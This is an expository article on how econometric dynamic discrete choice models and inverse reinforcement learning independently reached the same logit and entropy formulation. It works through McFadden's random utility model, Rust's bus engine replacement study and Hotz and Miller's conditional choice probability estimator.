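# How econometrics and machine learning separately developed the same model of sequential choice

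## Sequential choice, logit probabilities and entropy

Dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two families of statistical methods for inferring what people value from the decisions they make over time. Econometricians have estimated DDC models since the 1980s. IRL comes from machine learning, where Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a known numerical reward, whereas in IRL the researcher infers the reward from observed behaviour.

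Estimating people's preferences is useful because those preferences carry over to situations that the data do not contain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures and gives an example from each. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so its records hold little direct evidence on what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. In machine learning, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on it improved route quality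 by 16 to 24%.

### The Markov decision process

Both fields model the decision-maker's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a household decides each year whether to keep its car or replace it. The state *s* includes everything in the model that affects the decision, here the car's age and mileage, and the action *a* is to keep or to replace. The reward function r(s, a), which economists call flow or per-period utility, gives what the household gets this year from taking action *a* in state *s*. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance that next year's state will be s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to next year's reward relative to this year's.

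A policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state. Econometricians call the same object a conditional choice probability (CCP) and keep the word "policy" for what governments do. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward that the household can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows the policy from then on:

V_π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

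To find the best policy the household need not compare whole lifetimes of decisions. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that the highest attainable value V satisfies a recursive equation, which now bears his name:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The expression in square brackets is the choice-specific value Q(s, a), the reward of an action now plus the discounted value of what follows. V appears on both sides of the equation, but there is exactly one solution. If we substitute two guesses for V into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results is at most β times the largest gap between the guesses. Repeated substitution therefore converges to the same solution from any starting guess, though slowly when β is close to 1.

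A planner who knows the rewards, the transitions and the discount factor can solve the Bellman equation to find the best action in each state. Researchers in DDC and IRL instead observe states and actions, and try to infer the reward function that would explain those actions.

### Why a perfect optimiser does not fit the data

The model conflicts with real records of households' choices. An optimising household takes the action with the highest Q, and each state has only one such action unless two tie exactly. The model therefore predicts, with probability 1, the same action for every household whose car has the same age and mileage. In any actual sample, some of those households keep the car and others sell it.

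Statisticians usually compare candidate reward functions by their likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that a candidate assigns to each recorded choice. A single choice with probability zero makes the whole product zero. Because of the mismatch, nearly every candidate has a likelihood of zero, so likelihood cannot be used to rank them. Rawat and Rust call this statistical degeneracy.

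One approach is to assume that the household knows something the analyst doesn't, such as a noise in the gearbox or a new job in another town. Given that information, the household's choice is still the single best one, but it looks random to an analyst who sees only age and mileage. Another approach is to make the policy itself random, seeking behaviour that earns a good reward while staying as unpredictable as possible. For a single choice with no later consequences, both approaches lead to the same formula.

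### McFadden's random utility model

The economist Daniel McFadden developed the idea of hidden information for travel choices, such as whether to take the car or the bus. His working paper on the method, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, is dated November 1972. As he recalls in Access Magazine, the method came from the observation that when tastes differ, self-interest leads some people to one option and others to another, so the theory of a rational consumer yields choice probabilities. He drew on work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

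Suppose that option *a* gives a person utility r(a) + ε(a). The analyst can model r(a) from data such as fares and travel times, but only the person sees the shock ε(a). The person picks the option with the largest sum. To calculate choice probabilities, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the shocks. In McFadden's model, the shocks are independent across options and people, and each has a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, with cumulative distribution function F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)) (Imbens and Wooldridge 2007).

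This distribution has two convenient properties, which a set of University of Chicago course notes, *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), sets out under the distribution's other econometric name, Weibull. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables is again Gumbel, and the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. The choice probabilities follow in a few lines:

1. The chance that option *b* is worth less than some number x is exp(−exp(−(x − r(b)))).
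2. Multiplying these chances over several options gives exp(−exp(−(x − L))), where L = log Σ exp(r(b)). So the best of those options is itself a Gumbel variable, centred on L, the "log-sum" of their rewards.
3. Option *a* wins if it beats the best of the others. The gap between those two Gumbel variables is logistic, so *a* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(L − r(a))), with L taken over the other options only.

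Written out, the last expression is

π(a) = exp(r(a)) / Σ exp(r(b)),

with the sum now over all the options. Econometricians call this the multinomial logit formula and machine learning researchers call it softmax. If the shocks are σ times as large, r(a)/σ replaces r(a) throughout. As σ shrinks towards zero the person almost always takes the option with the best r, and as it grows the odds approach an even split. Choices reveal only the ratio of rewards to σ, so analysts commonly set σ to 1.

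Wegener and Graef (1982), in *Estimating Multiattribute Spatial Choice Models*, remarked that nobody can test the Gumbel assumption. The assumption can also lead to implausible predictions, because it makes the odds between two options depend only on those two, whatever else is available, as in the choice axiom Luce proposed in 1959. If a commuter is as likely to drive as to take a red bus, and the operator adds an identical blue bus, the formula gives each of the three a third of the trips, although one would expect the car to keep its half.

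McFadden tested the model by forecasting use of the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway around San Francisco before it opened. The official forecast, loosely based on older methods, was that the trains would carry about 15% of work trips. His team predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He says they were partly right for the wrong reasons, because they overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. The result is good evidence that models of individual choice can forecast, but weaker evidence for any particular distribution of the shocks.

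### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

The other route begins in communication theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a set of probabilities as

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and it is highest, at log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule of inference based on entropy. Of all the distributions that agree with what is known, such as a few averages, one should adopt the distribution with the highest entropy, because any other would assume something extra.

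Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, illustrates the rule with an impurity atom that may sit at any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown only that cos(kx) averages 0.3, where kx is an angle that varies from site to site. The distribution with the highest entropy then gives each site a probability proportional to exp(λ cos(kx)), and the known average fixes λ at 0.63. He also shows that, in general, if the known facts are averages of several functions, the probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those functions. Replacing the sites with options, and the cosine with fares and travel times, gives the logit formula.

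It is more usual now to put reward and entropy into one objective. Let a person, or an analyst on the person's behalf, choose probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a) r(a) + σH,

where σ sets the worth of a unit of entropy. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier μ takes care of that condition. Differentiating with respect to p(a) gives

r(a) − σ(log p(a) + 1) − μ = 0,

so log p(a) equals r(a)/σ plus a constant that is the same for every option. Hence p(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/σ), and dividing by the sum gives the logit formula again, with no shock anywhere in the argument. Jaynes's version fixes the average reward and maximises entropy; this one trades the two off at a price. The solutions have the same form, with his λ equal to 1/σ.

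### A worked case

Suppose the train has a reward of 0 and the bus a reward of −1, with σ = 1. In the random utility model, the commuter takes the bus only if the bus's shock exceeds the train's by more than 1. The difference between the shocks follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of this is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, which leaves 73% for the train. In the entropy model, we can try several policies and compare their totals of expected reward plus entropy.

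| Chance of taking the train | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 73% | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

The total peaks at the same 73%. Its maximum, 0.31, is the log-sum of the two rewards, log(1 + e⁻¹). If the shocks average zero, this is also what the commuter in McFadden's model can expect from the better of the two options. The observable rewards contribute −0.27 to that expectation, so the shocks must contribute 0.58, which is the entropy. For an econometrician, entropy is therefore the average benefit that people get from circumstances they can see but the analyst cannot.

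Transport planners can make wrong forecasts if they leave out the entropy term. Gaudry and Quinet (2012) proved in *Shannon's measure of information, path averages* that the average utility of several routes, weighted by how often travellers use them, is lower than the log-sum by exactly the entropy. In a simulation calibrated to Greater Paris, where public transport carried 36% of daily trips, replacing the log-sum with this average lowered public transport's predicted share to 22%.

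The two derivations still differ in what they imply about the commuter. Under random utility, the 27% who take the bus are each choosing the option that is better for them. If entropy merely represents noise in behaviour, they are choosing the worse one. Researchers cannot tell from trip data which interpretation is right, because both give every trip the same probability. Rawat and Rust, writing from the econometric side, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. But they cite Matejka and McKay (2015), who derive logit probabilities for a one-off choice by assuming that learning about the options takes effort, which they measure using entropy.

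### The link in transport research

Transport researchers had found the connection long before anyone used entropy in IRL. Planners in the 1960s relied on the gravity model, in which the number of trips between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. Alan Wilson realised in 1966 that he could derive this model by maximising entropy. He published the derivation in 1967 and used the method to build a class of urban models in *Entropy in Urban and Regional Modelling* (1970). Others were pursuing similar ideas. *Traffic Distribution and Entropy* (Tomlin and Tomlin, 1968), a short article in *Nature*, cites Wilson and a 1966 report by J. D. Murchland.

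McFadden's work was in part a reaction against gravity models, which he found too coarse and without any basis in behaviour. Transport research thus had an entropy school and a utility school modelling the same trips, and during the 1970s people noticed how similar their formulas were. Williams (1977), in *On the Formation of Travel Demand Models and Economic Evaluation Measures*, worked out what random utility theory requires of travel models, and Wegener and Graef credit that article with showing that the two kinds of model are formally identical. In their own paper of September 1982, they derive the logit formula first from Gumbel shocks and then from an entropy Lagrangian.

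The fullest statement came five months later, when Anas (1983) proved in *Discrete choice theory, information theory and the multinomial logit and gravity models* that an analyst can derive the multinomial logit model by either method and get identical estimates from both. The identical estimates are the less obvious result. If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes with unknown weights, maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the observed total of that attribute minus the total the model predicts, so setting the derivatives to zero makes the two totals equal. Jaynes's method imposes the same equality, of totals or averages, as a constraint from the start, so both procedures arrive at the same weights. Anas concluded that the schools held two equivalent views of one problem,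 and that a model's behavioural content comes from how analysts specify it and aggregate their data.

Even the combined objective, reward plus entropy, had been published by 1988. Gaudry and Quinet trace it to Anderson and colleagues, who gave a representative consumer a utility function with an entropy term that represented a taste for variety.

All of this concerns single choices, where taking the bus today does not affect tomorrow's options. John Rust added the Gumbel shock to the Markov decision process, which models sequential choices, in 1987, four years after Anas's proof. Brian Ziebart and colleagues added entropy to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008.

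## Rust's 1987 model of bus engine replacement

Economists in the 1980s wanted to recover rewards, and not merely describe choices, so that they could forecast the effects of new policies. Jacob Marschak in 1953 and Robert Lucas in 1976 had argued that statistical summaries of past behaviour can make these forecasts badly wrong, because people behave differently once a policy changes the problem they face. Suppose a regression shows how often haulage firms replace lorries of each age. A new tax on lorries changes the best age for replacement, so the old regression no longer describes what the firms do. An economist who knows the firms' costs can add the tax and solve their decision problem again. Econometricians call the regression a reduced-form model and the model of costs and decisions a structural model. Rawat and Rust trace the structural approach to work in the 1940s at the Cowles Foundation,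 an economics research institute.

By 1982 Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton had a structural method for continuous choices, such as how much to save. At the best level of saving, saving slightly more or less brings no gain, and economists can estimate preferences from that condition without solving the whole decision problem. But Rust (1985) pointed out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* that the method does not work for a choice such as whether to replace a machine, because there is no slightly larger or smaller option to compare. The method also requires the economist to observe everything that affects the reward.

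A few economists had found ways to estimate particular models of discrete choices over time. Miller's *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (1984) modelled workers who learn how well a job suits them only by doing it, and showed that young and inexperienced workers do best to start with jobs that carry a certain kind of risk. Kenneth Wolpin (1984) modelled Malaysian women's decisions about how many children to have and when, solving the problem backwards from the last fertile year. Ariel Pakes (1986) modelled European firms' decisions to renew patents or let them lapse, and used simulated patent earnings to calculate how likely each outcome was. Rust called these methods ingenious but noted that each fitted only its own application.

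John Rust, who had written his doctorate under McFadden and was then at the University of Wisconsin, wanted a general method. He set it out in a theoretical paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, published in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization* in 1988. He wrote the study that made the method famous after that paper but published it first, in *Econometrica* in 1987. Rust says on a page about his software, *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, that the study was meant to give the theory a concrete application. The study won the 1992 Frisch Medal for the best empirical paper in *Econometrica* over the preceding five years.

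### Harold Zurcher's buses

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could keep the engine and carry out normal maintenance, or replace it with one that the company's workshop had rebuilt. If a part fails on an engine with few miles, it makes sense to repair the part. On an engine with many miles, other parts will probably fail soon, so it may be cheaper to replace the whole engine before it breaks down on the road.

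Zurcher's choices were a fair test of a theory that assumes people decide optimally, because he had more than 20 years' experience and good reason to do his job well. Studying one person also avoided the errors that come from averaging over many different decision-makers. Rust conceded that few people would be much interested in Zurcher or his engines.

Zurcher supplied maintenance records and monthly odometer readings for 162 buses, from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest, which gave him 8,156 monthly observations. He left out the older buses partly because the company had moved them to charter work and quiet routes, and his model did not include lighter use as an alternative to frequent maintenance.

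According to the records, replacing an engine cost $7,513 on average for the buses bought in 1975 (group 4) and $9,499 for the newer ones (groups 1 to 3). Yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles and nearly 15 months earlier on average.

Rust began with a model in which the decision to replace an engine depended only on its mileage. The optimal policy in this model is to keep every engine until it reaches a certain mileage and then replace it. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000, so no single threshold could account for his decisions, and the model gave the data a probability of zero. The usual remedy was to add a random error to the predicted decision. Rust objected that this was inconsistent, because the economist would be assuming that Zurcher solved his problem optimally and then departed from the solution at random. Rust instead made the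 error part of Zurcher's problem, treating it as information that Zurcher had but the analyst lacked.

Researchers in operations research had long started from known costs and worked out the best replacement policy. Rust wrote in a footnote that he was solving the "inverse" problem, inferring the objective from the observed decisions. He also used the word in the title of a manuscript in his reference list, "An Inverse Estimation Algorithm for Discrete Control Processes". Ng and Russell used the same word for the same task 13 years later.

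### The reward function

In Rust's model the state *s* is the mileage since the last engine replacement, which he divided into 90 cells of 5,000 miles each. The observable part of the monthly reward is a cost with a minus sign:

r(s, keep) = −c(s)

r(s, replace) = −RC − c(0).

RC is the cost of a replacement engine, net of the old one's scrap value. The operating cost c(s) covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had no separate data on these items, so he estimated only their total. In his preferred version the cost is linear, c(s) = 0.001 × θ × s, with *s* counted in cells. This makes c(0) zero, which is harmless because adding the same amount to the cost of both actions would not change any decision.

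If Zurcher keeps a bus's engine, the bus moves up by zero, one or two cells in a month. For the 1975 buses, the probabilities were 39%, 60% and 1%. If he replaces the engine, the count restarts from zero. Rust set the monthly discount factor β at 0.9999, equivalent to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year.

### From Gumbel shocks to the soft Bellman equation

Three assumptions turn this decision problem into a formula for choice probabilities.

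1. Additive shocks. The full reward for action *a* is r(s, a) + ε(a), with a separate shock for each action. Zurcher sees both shocks before he decides.
2. Conditional independence. The joint probability of next month's mileage and shocks splits into two factors, p(s′, ε′ | s, ε, a) = g(ε′ | s′) p(s′ | s, a). This month's shocks can therefore influence the future only through the action Zurcher takes.
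3. Gumbel distribution. The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale σ = 1.

With additive shocks, the ordinary Bellman equation for Zurcher's problem is

V(s, ε) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + ε(a) + β E( V(s′, ε′) | s, ε, a ) ].

This is hard to solve as it stands. The shocks are continuous and have no upper or lower limit, so even a rough grid of their possible values, combined with every mileage, would have been too large for a computer. Conditional independence removes the difficulty. Once we know the mileage and the action, this month's shocks carry no further information about next month, so the expectation at the end of the equation does not depend on ε. Let V(s) be the average of V(s, ε) over the shocks, which is the value of arriving at mileage *s* before seeing them. The choice-specific value is then

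Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

and the Bellman equation shrinks to V(s, ε) = maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + ε(a) ]. This has the same form as McFadden's choice between the car and the bus, with Q in place of the immediate reward.

Under the Gumbel assumption the average of that maximum is the log-sum, as in the static case:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) ).

Substituting the definition of Q gives an equation in V alone:

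V(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ).

This is the soft Bellman equation. It differs from Bellman's original only in having the logarithm of a sum of exponentials where the maximum used to be. The choice probabilities follow from the static argument too:

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) ) / Σ_b exp( Q(s, b) ).

Rust wrote the same recursion in terms of each action's expected future value. If actions don't affect future states, the future term is equal for every action and cancels, leaving McFadden's static logit model as a special case.

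In Rust's derivation, Zurcher takes the true maximum every month, and the log-sum is the exact average of that maximum. *Rust (1987) Part 1*, a set of course notes on the model, instead introduces the log-sum as a smooth approximation to the maximum, which is useful because numerical optimisers need derivatives.

The theoretical paper contains a more general result that holds for any distribution of the shocks. The probability of an action equals the derivative of the average best value with respect to that action's Q. Rust took this result from the travel-demand literature, crediting Williams (1977) and Daly and Zachary (1979). Imagine many managers in the same observed state, each with different shocks. If replacing an engine becomes worth slightly more, only the managers who replace will gain, so the average gain is the increase times the share who replace. With Gumbel shocks, differentiating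 the log-sum gives the logit formula. With normally distributed shocks, the average best value has no simple formula, so the computer has to integrate numerically. Rust recommended the Gumbel distribution largely because it saves computing time.

For the 1975 buses, Rust estimated the replacement cost RC at 10.08, in units of the shock scale σ. If a bus already has a new engine, keeping and replacing it lead to the same future, so the values of the two choices differ only by RC. The probability of replacement is therefore 1/(1 + exp(10.08)), or about 1 in 24,000. The gap between the two values narrows as the miles accumulate. At 450,000 miles, Rust's estimated probability of replacement was about 7% a month, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.6.

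### What the shocks stand for

Rust gave the shocks a concrete meaning. A large negative shock to keeping the engine might be a component failure that sends the bus to the workshop, and a large positive shock might be a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. A large negative shock to replacement could mean that every service bay is full or that no rebuilt engine is ready. Empty bays and spare engines would make the shock positive. Zurcher knew these things when he decided whether to replace an engine, but Rust's records did not include them.

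These circumstances matter a great deal in the estimated model. Rust knew the dollar cost of a replacement engine, so he could convert the other estimates into dollars. Each monthly shock has a standard deviation of roughly $1,000, far more than the monthly difference in running costs between a new engine and an old one.

Conditional independence fits some of these examples better than others. A driver's good report may well matter for only one month. But a fault that Zurcher notices and leaves unrepaired will still be there the next month, and the assumption rules out this persistence unless mileage accounts for it. Rust also treated the buses as independent, and a referee objected that a shortage of service bays would delay work on several buses at once. Rust agreed but expected the effect to be minor compared with that of conditional independence, which he considered a strong assumption.

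Rust tested the assumption that the shocks are unrelated from month to month. If it holds, last month's decision should not help to predict this month's once the analyst knows the mileage. He found no strong evidence that it did for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but he found such evidence for the newer buses (p = 0.004), and the evidence for all 104 buses together was overwhelming. He suspected lasting differences between individual buses, which would make a bus's shocks look related over time. The model is therefore easiest to defend for the 1975 buses, which he used for his forecasts.

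### The nested fixed point algorithm

To estimate θ and RC, Rust needed the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions under any trial values of the two. Conditional independence makes the likelihood a simple product over months:

L = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

The mileage probabilities p can be estimated first, from the odometer readings alone. The choice probabilities π are harder to estimate because they depend on V, which has no explicit formula. V is defined as the solution of the soft Bellman equation, and that solution changes with θ and RC.

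Rust's nested fixed point algorithm (NFXP) therefore has one loop inside another. The outer loop sets values of θ and RC. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those values, and the computer uses the solution to calculate Q, then the choice probabilities, then the likelihood. The outer loop then moves to values that should raise the likelihood, and the inner loop starts again. The search stops when no change in θ and RC raises the likelihood.

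The inner loop always has exactly one solution to find, because the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is a contraction, like that of the ordinary one. If two guesses at V differ by at most *d* at every mileage, the expected future values under them also differ by at most *d*, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. After discounting, the Q values differ by at most βd. For any pair of shocks, the larger of the two sums Q + ε then differs by at most βd, and so does its average over the shocks. Each substitution therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most β. Rust proved this for general shock distributions.

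With β at 0.9999, however, guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the error takes about 23,000 substitutions. Rust instead used Newton's method, which replaces the equation with a linear approximation at the current guess, solves that, and repeats. This works very well because the function is smooth. Rust reported that his IBM PC found the 90 values to 16 decimal places in two Newton steps, which took about a minute. The same calculation yields the derivatives of V with respect to the parameters, which the outer loop uses to choose the next parameter values to try. On a data set of about 16,000 monthly observations, evaluating the likelihood and its derivatives once took four minutes in all.

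A minute was tolerable for a problem with one state variable, but the outer loop needs a new solution for every trial value, and the computation each solution requires rises steeply with the number of states. If Rust had tracked a second variable, also with 90 possible values, the model would have had 8,100 states. Since the work of solving a general system of linear equations grows with the cube of its size, each Newton step would have needed about 730,000 times as much arithmetic. A solution that took a minute for the original problem would have taken more than a year for a single trial value. Special structure can reduce the computation (Rust could halve his own time by exploiting the many zeros in the transition matrix), but the inner loop still limited the models that economists could estimate and gave them a strong incentive to look for estimators that needed less computation.

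Much of the theoretical paper deals with the method's statistical properties. Rust proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of observed people grows, and that their errors are approximately normal in large samples. These results allowed him to attach standard errors to his estimates of Zurcher's costs. The results hold only if the model is correct, including the form chosen for the reward function and the distribution of the shocks.

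### What Rust found

The main estimates, with the linear cost function and standard errors in brackets, were these:

| | Newer buses (groups 1–3) | 1975 buses (group 4) | All 104 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly observations | 3,864 | 4,292 | 8,156 |
| Replacement cost, RC | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) | 9.76 (1.23) |
| Rise in operating cost, θ | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) | 2.63 (0.62) |
| Actual replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 | $8,062 |

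Rust estimated that monthly operating cost rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, against $1.70 on the 1975 ones. Zurcher apparently believed that costs rose more than twice as fast on the newer buses, which would explain why he replaced their engines sooner despite the higher price. These are the costs as Zurcher perceived them, which Rust inferred from his decisions. Rust had no maintenance accounts to compare them with.

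To test whether Zurcher looked ahead, Rust also estimated a version with β = 0, in which the manager weighs only this month's costs. The forward-looking model fitted better, with p-values of 0.03 for the newer buses, 0.05 for the 1975 buses and below 0.001 for all the buses together. Rust wrote that the data clearly rejected the short-sighted model, which is a rather strong claim for the 1975 buses alone. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, found discrepancies in how Rust and later archives had processed the records. Correcting them changed the estimates modestly and the p-values very little.

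The size of the estimated costs is a better argument against short-sightedness. A manager who ignores the future will replace an engine only if it is already very expensive to run. With β = 0, θ must therefore be about 30 times as large as in the forward-looking model to explain Zurcher's decisions on the 1975 buses. In the forward-looking model, a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs about $100 a month more to run than one with a new engine. With β = 0, the difference is over $4,000 a month, and Rust considered such a rapid rise in costs implausible.

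Rust could not estimate the discount factor β precisely. Values of 0.98 and 0.999999 fitted about as well as 0.9999, because a lower discount factor and a higher replacement cost both lead to later replacement. He noted in a footnote that without some prior knowledge of the reward function, no amount of data would be enough to determine β.

The shape of the cost function was uncertain too. Rust tried several curves, and his statistical tests could not reject any of those he managed to fit. They differed mainly beyond 300,000 miles, where he had few observations. With a cubic cost function, the probability of replacement rose sharply at high mileage; with a quadratic one, it eventually fell. Rust chose between them partly by asking Zurcher, who said the linear and square-root versions best described his own behaviour. In both, the monthly probability levels off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles.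 Zurcher explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage, and that an old engine with many replaced parts is not about to fall apart. Few econometricians can ask the person they are modelling to judge their curves, although Zurcher was assessing finished curves rather than predicting his future decisions.

### The demand for replacement engines

Rust wanted the cost estimates to answer questions about conditions that Madison had never experienced. His example was how many engines the company would need if engine prices changed. Past prices had hardly moved, so a regression of replacements on prices would have revealed little about demand at other prices. The observations would all lie close to a single point, and many different demand curves can pass through it.

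With a structural model, Rust could calculate the demand curve for replacement engines. He held the operating costs, mileage probabilities, discount factor and distribution of the shocks at their estimated or assumed values, and changed only the replacement cost, RC. For each value of RC, he solved the soft Bellman equation again to get the replacement probability at every mileage. He then used these probabilities to calculate a fleet's long-run distribution across the 90 mileage cells and the number of engines it would use in a year.

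Before relying on the long-run calculation, Rust compared it with the records for the 1975 buses. The predicted average mileage at replacement was 287,892, and the actual average was 257,336. The difference is less than half the standard deviation of the actual mileages. At that rate, each bus would need a new engine roughly every eight years.

Rust then drew two demand curves for the 1975 buses, one from the forward-looking model and one from the short-sighted model, in which β = 0. The curves cross at $4,343, the price of the parts for an actual replacement, because he had fitted both models to decisions made at about that price. The short-sighted model predicts a much stronger response to price, with more replacements than the forward-looking model when engines are cheaper than that and fewer when they are more expensive. Two models that fit the same history almost equally well can therefore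 give quite different forecasts, and the choice between them depends on beliefs about Zurcher's foresight and costs. Rust had no price change to check either curve against.

Forecasts of this kind became the central purpose of DDC research. Rawat and Rust still describe predicting policy effects as its priority, whereas IRL researchers mainly want to train machines from demonstrations. Reproducing the observed choices may be enough for a machine that will work under the same conditions as the demonstrator. An economist predicting the effect of a new price also needs the estimated rewards to remain valid when the price changes.

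## Hotz and Miller's estimator and the structural literature after it

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm (NFXP) solves the decision problem again for every trial value of the parameters. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed how to estimate the same kind of model without solving it. If the people in the data choose optimally, they have already solved the problem. The share of them who take each action reflects how they value the future, so an analyst can use those shares in place of a computed solution.

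### From choice probabilities back to values

In the logit rule, the probabilities of all the actions in a state have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. Taking logarithms gives

log[ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

An analyst with enough data can estimate the left-hand side by counting choices, without computing the right-hand side, which takes up most of NFXP's running time. Suppose Zurcher replaced 70 engines in 1,000 monthly records of buses at a certain mileage. The logarithm of 930/70 is about 2.6, so the analyst can infer, without knowing anything about Zurcher's costs, that keeping the engine at that mileage is worth about 2.6 units more to him than replacing it.

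Hotz and Miller proved that only one set of value differences can produce a given set of choice probabilities, as long as the shocks are additive, conditionally independent and have a well-defined density. For Gumbel shocks, the differences can be calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities, but most other distributions have no such simple formula.

The analyst also needs the average shock that people receive from the action they choose. This average is above zero even if each shock averages zero, because people tend to choose an action when its shock is favourable. For Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale 1,

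E[ ε(a) | a is chosen in s ] = −log π(a | s),

a result that Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives from the distribution of the largest of several Gumbel variables. In the example, the average shock is about 2.7 in the months when Zurcher replaces the engine and 0.07 in the months when he keeps it. It takes unusual circumstances to make him do the unusual thing. Weighting the two averages by how often he takes each action gives the entropy of his policy.

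With this result, we can write the value of a state as

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − log π(a | s) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

These equations have the same solution as the soft Bellman equation. But if the analyst already has values for π, the equations are linear in V, with one for each state, so a computer can solve them directly.

### The two steps

The method is simplest if the reward is a weighted sum of known functions of the state and action, which machine learning researchers call features:

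r(s, a) = θ₁ f₁(s, a) + … + θ_K f_K(s, a).

Rust's bus model has this form. One feature is −1 for replacing and 0 for keeping, and its weight is the replacement cost. The other is −0.001 × s for keeping and 0 for replacing, and its weight is the rise in operating cost. For rewards of this kind, Rawat and Rust set out the estimator as follows.

1. Estimate π̂(a | s) as the share of observations in state *s* in which people took action *a*, and estimate the transition probabilities p̂(s′ | s, a) in the same way.

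2. Calculate the discounted total of each feature that a person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*:

Fₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π̂(a′ | s′) Fₖ(s′, a′).

Calculate the discounted total of the future shocks too:

D(s, a) = β Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π̂(a′ | s′) [ −log π̂(a′ | s′) + D(s′, a′) ].

The choice-specific value is then Q_θ(s, a) = Σₖ θₖ Fₖ(s, a) + D(s, a). Substituting it into the logit formula gives the probability of each choice, and the estimated weights θ are those that make the observed choices most probable.

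For the buses, the F for the replacement cost is minus the discounted number of engines the bus will need from now on. Neither F nor D depends on θ, so the computer calculates them once, by solving K + 1 sets of linear equations. Estimating θ is then no harder than fitting McFadden's static logit model with the F's as explanatory variables.

### Contraception and family size

Hotz and Miller applied their method to married couples in the United States. Each year a couple could use no contraception, use a temporary method such as the pill, or choose sterilisation. The state included both partners' ages and education and the age of every child. With so many states, solving the problem for each trial value of θ would have taken too much computation to be practical.

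Sterilisation made the calculation even shorter than the general method. It is irreversible, so a sterilised couple has no further contraceptive decisions to make, and the value of sterilisation follows directly from the rewards. The logit rule also implies that V(s) = Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) for every action *a*. Applying this to sterilisation next year gives

V(s′) = Q(s′, sterilise) − log π(sterilise | s′).

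The last term is the value to a couple of still having the other options. It is large when few couples in the same position choose sterilisation. The analyst therefore needs only next year's choice probabilities, instead of those for every later year of the couple's life.

Hotz and Miller used data on 2,088 white couples from the National Fertility Survey, which interviewed them in 1970 and again at the start of 1976. Of these couples, 796 chose sterilisation during the period. In about 18% of the 10,257 yearly observations the couple used no contraception, in 74% they used a temporary method, and in 8% they chose sterilisation. Few couples had identical histories, so Hotz and Miller estimated each choice probability as a weighted average over all couples, giving the most weight to the most similar couples.

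The model separated two effects of a wife's age. The rewards alone gave older couples more reason to avoid a pregnancy. But older women were less likely to conceive, which made contraception less necessary. The second effect was stronger, and with each additional year of the wife's age, a couple became 9.8% more likely to use no contraception.

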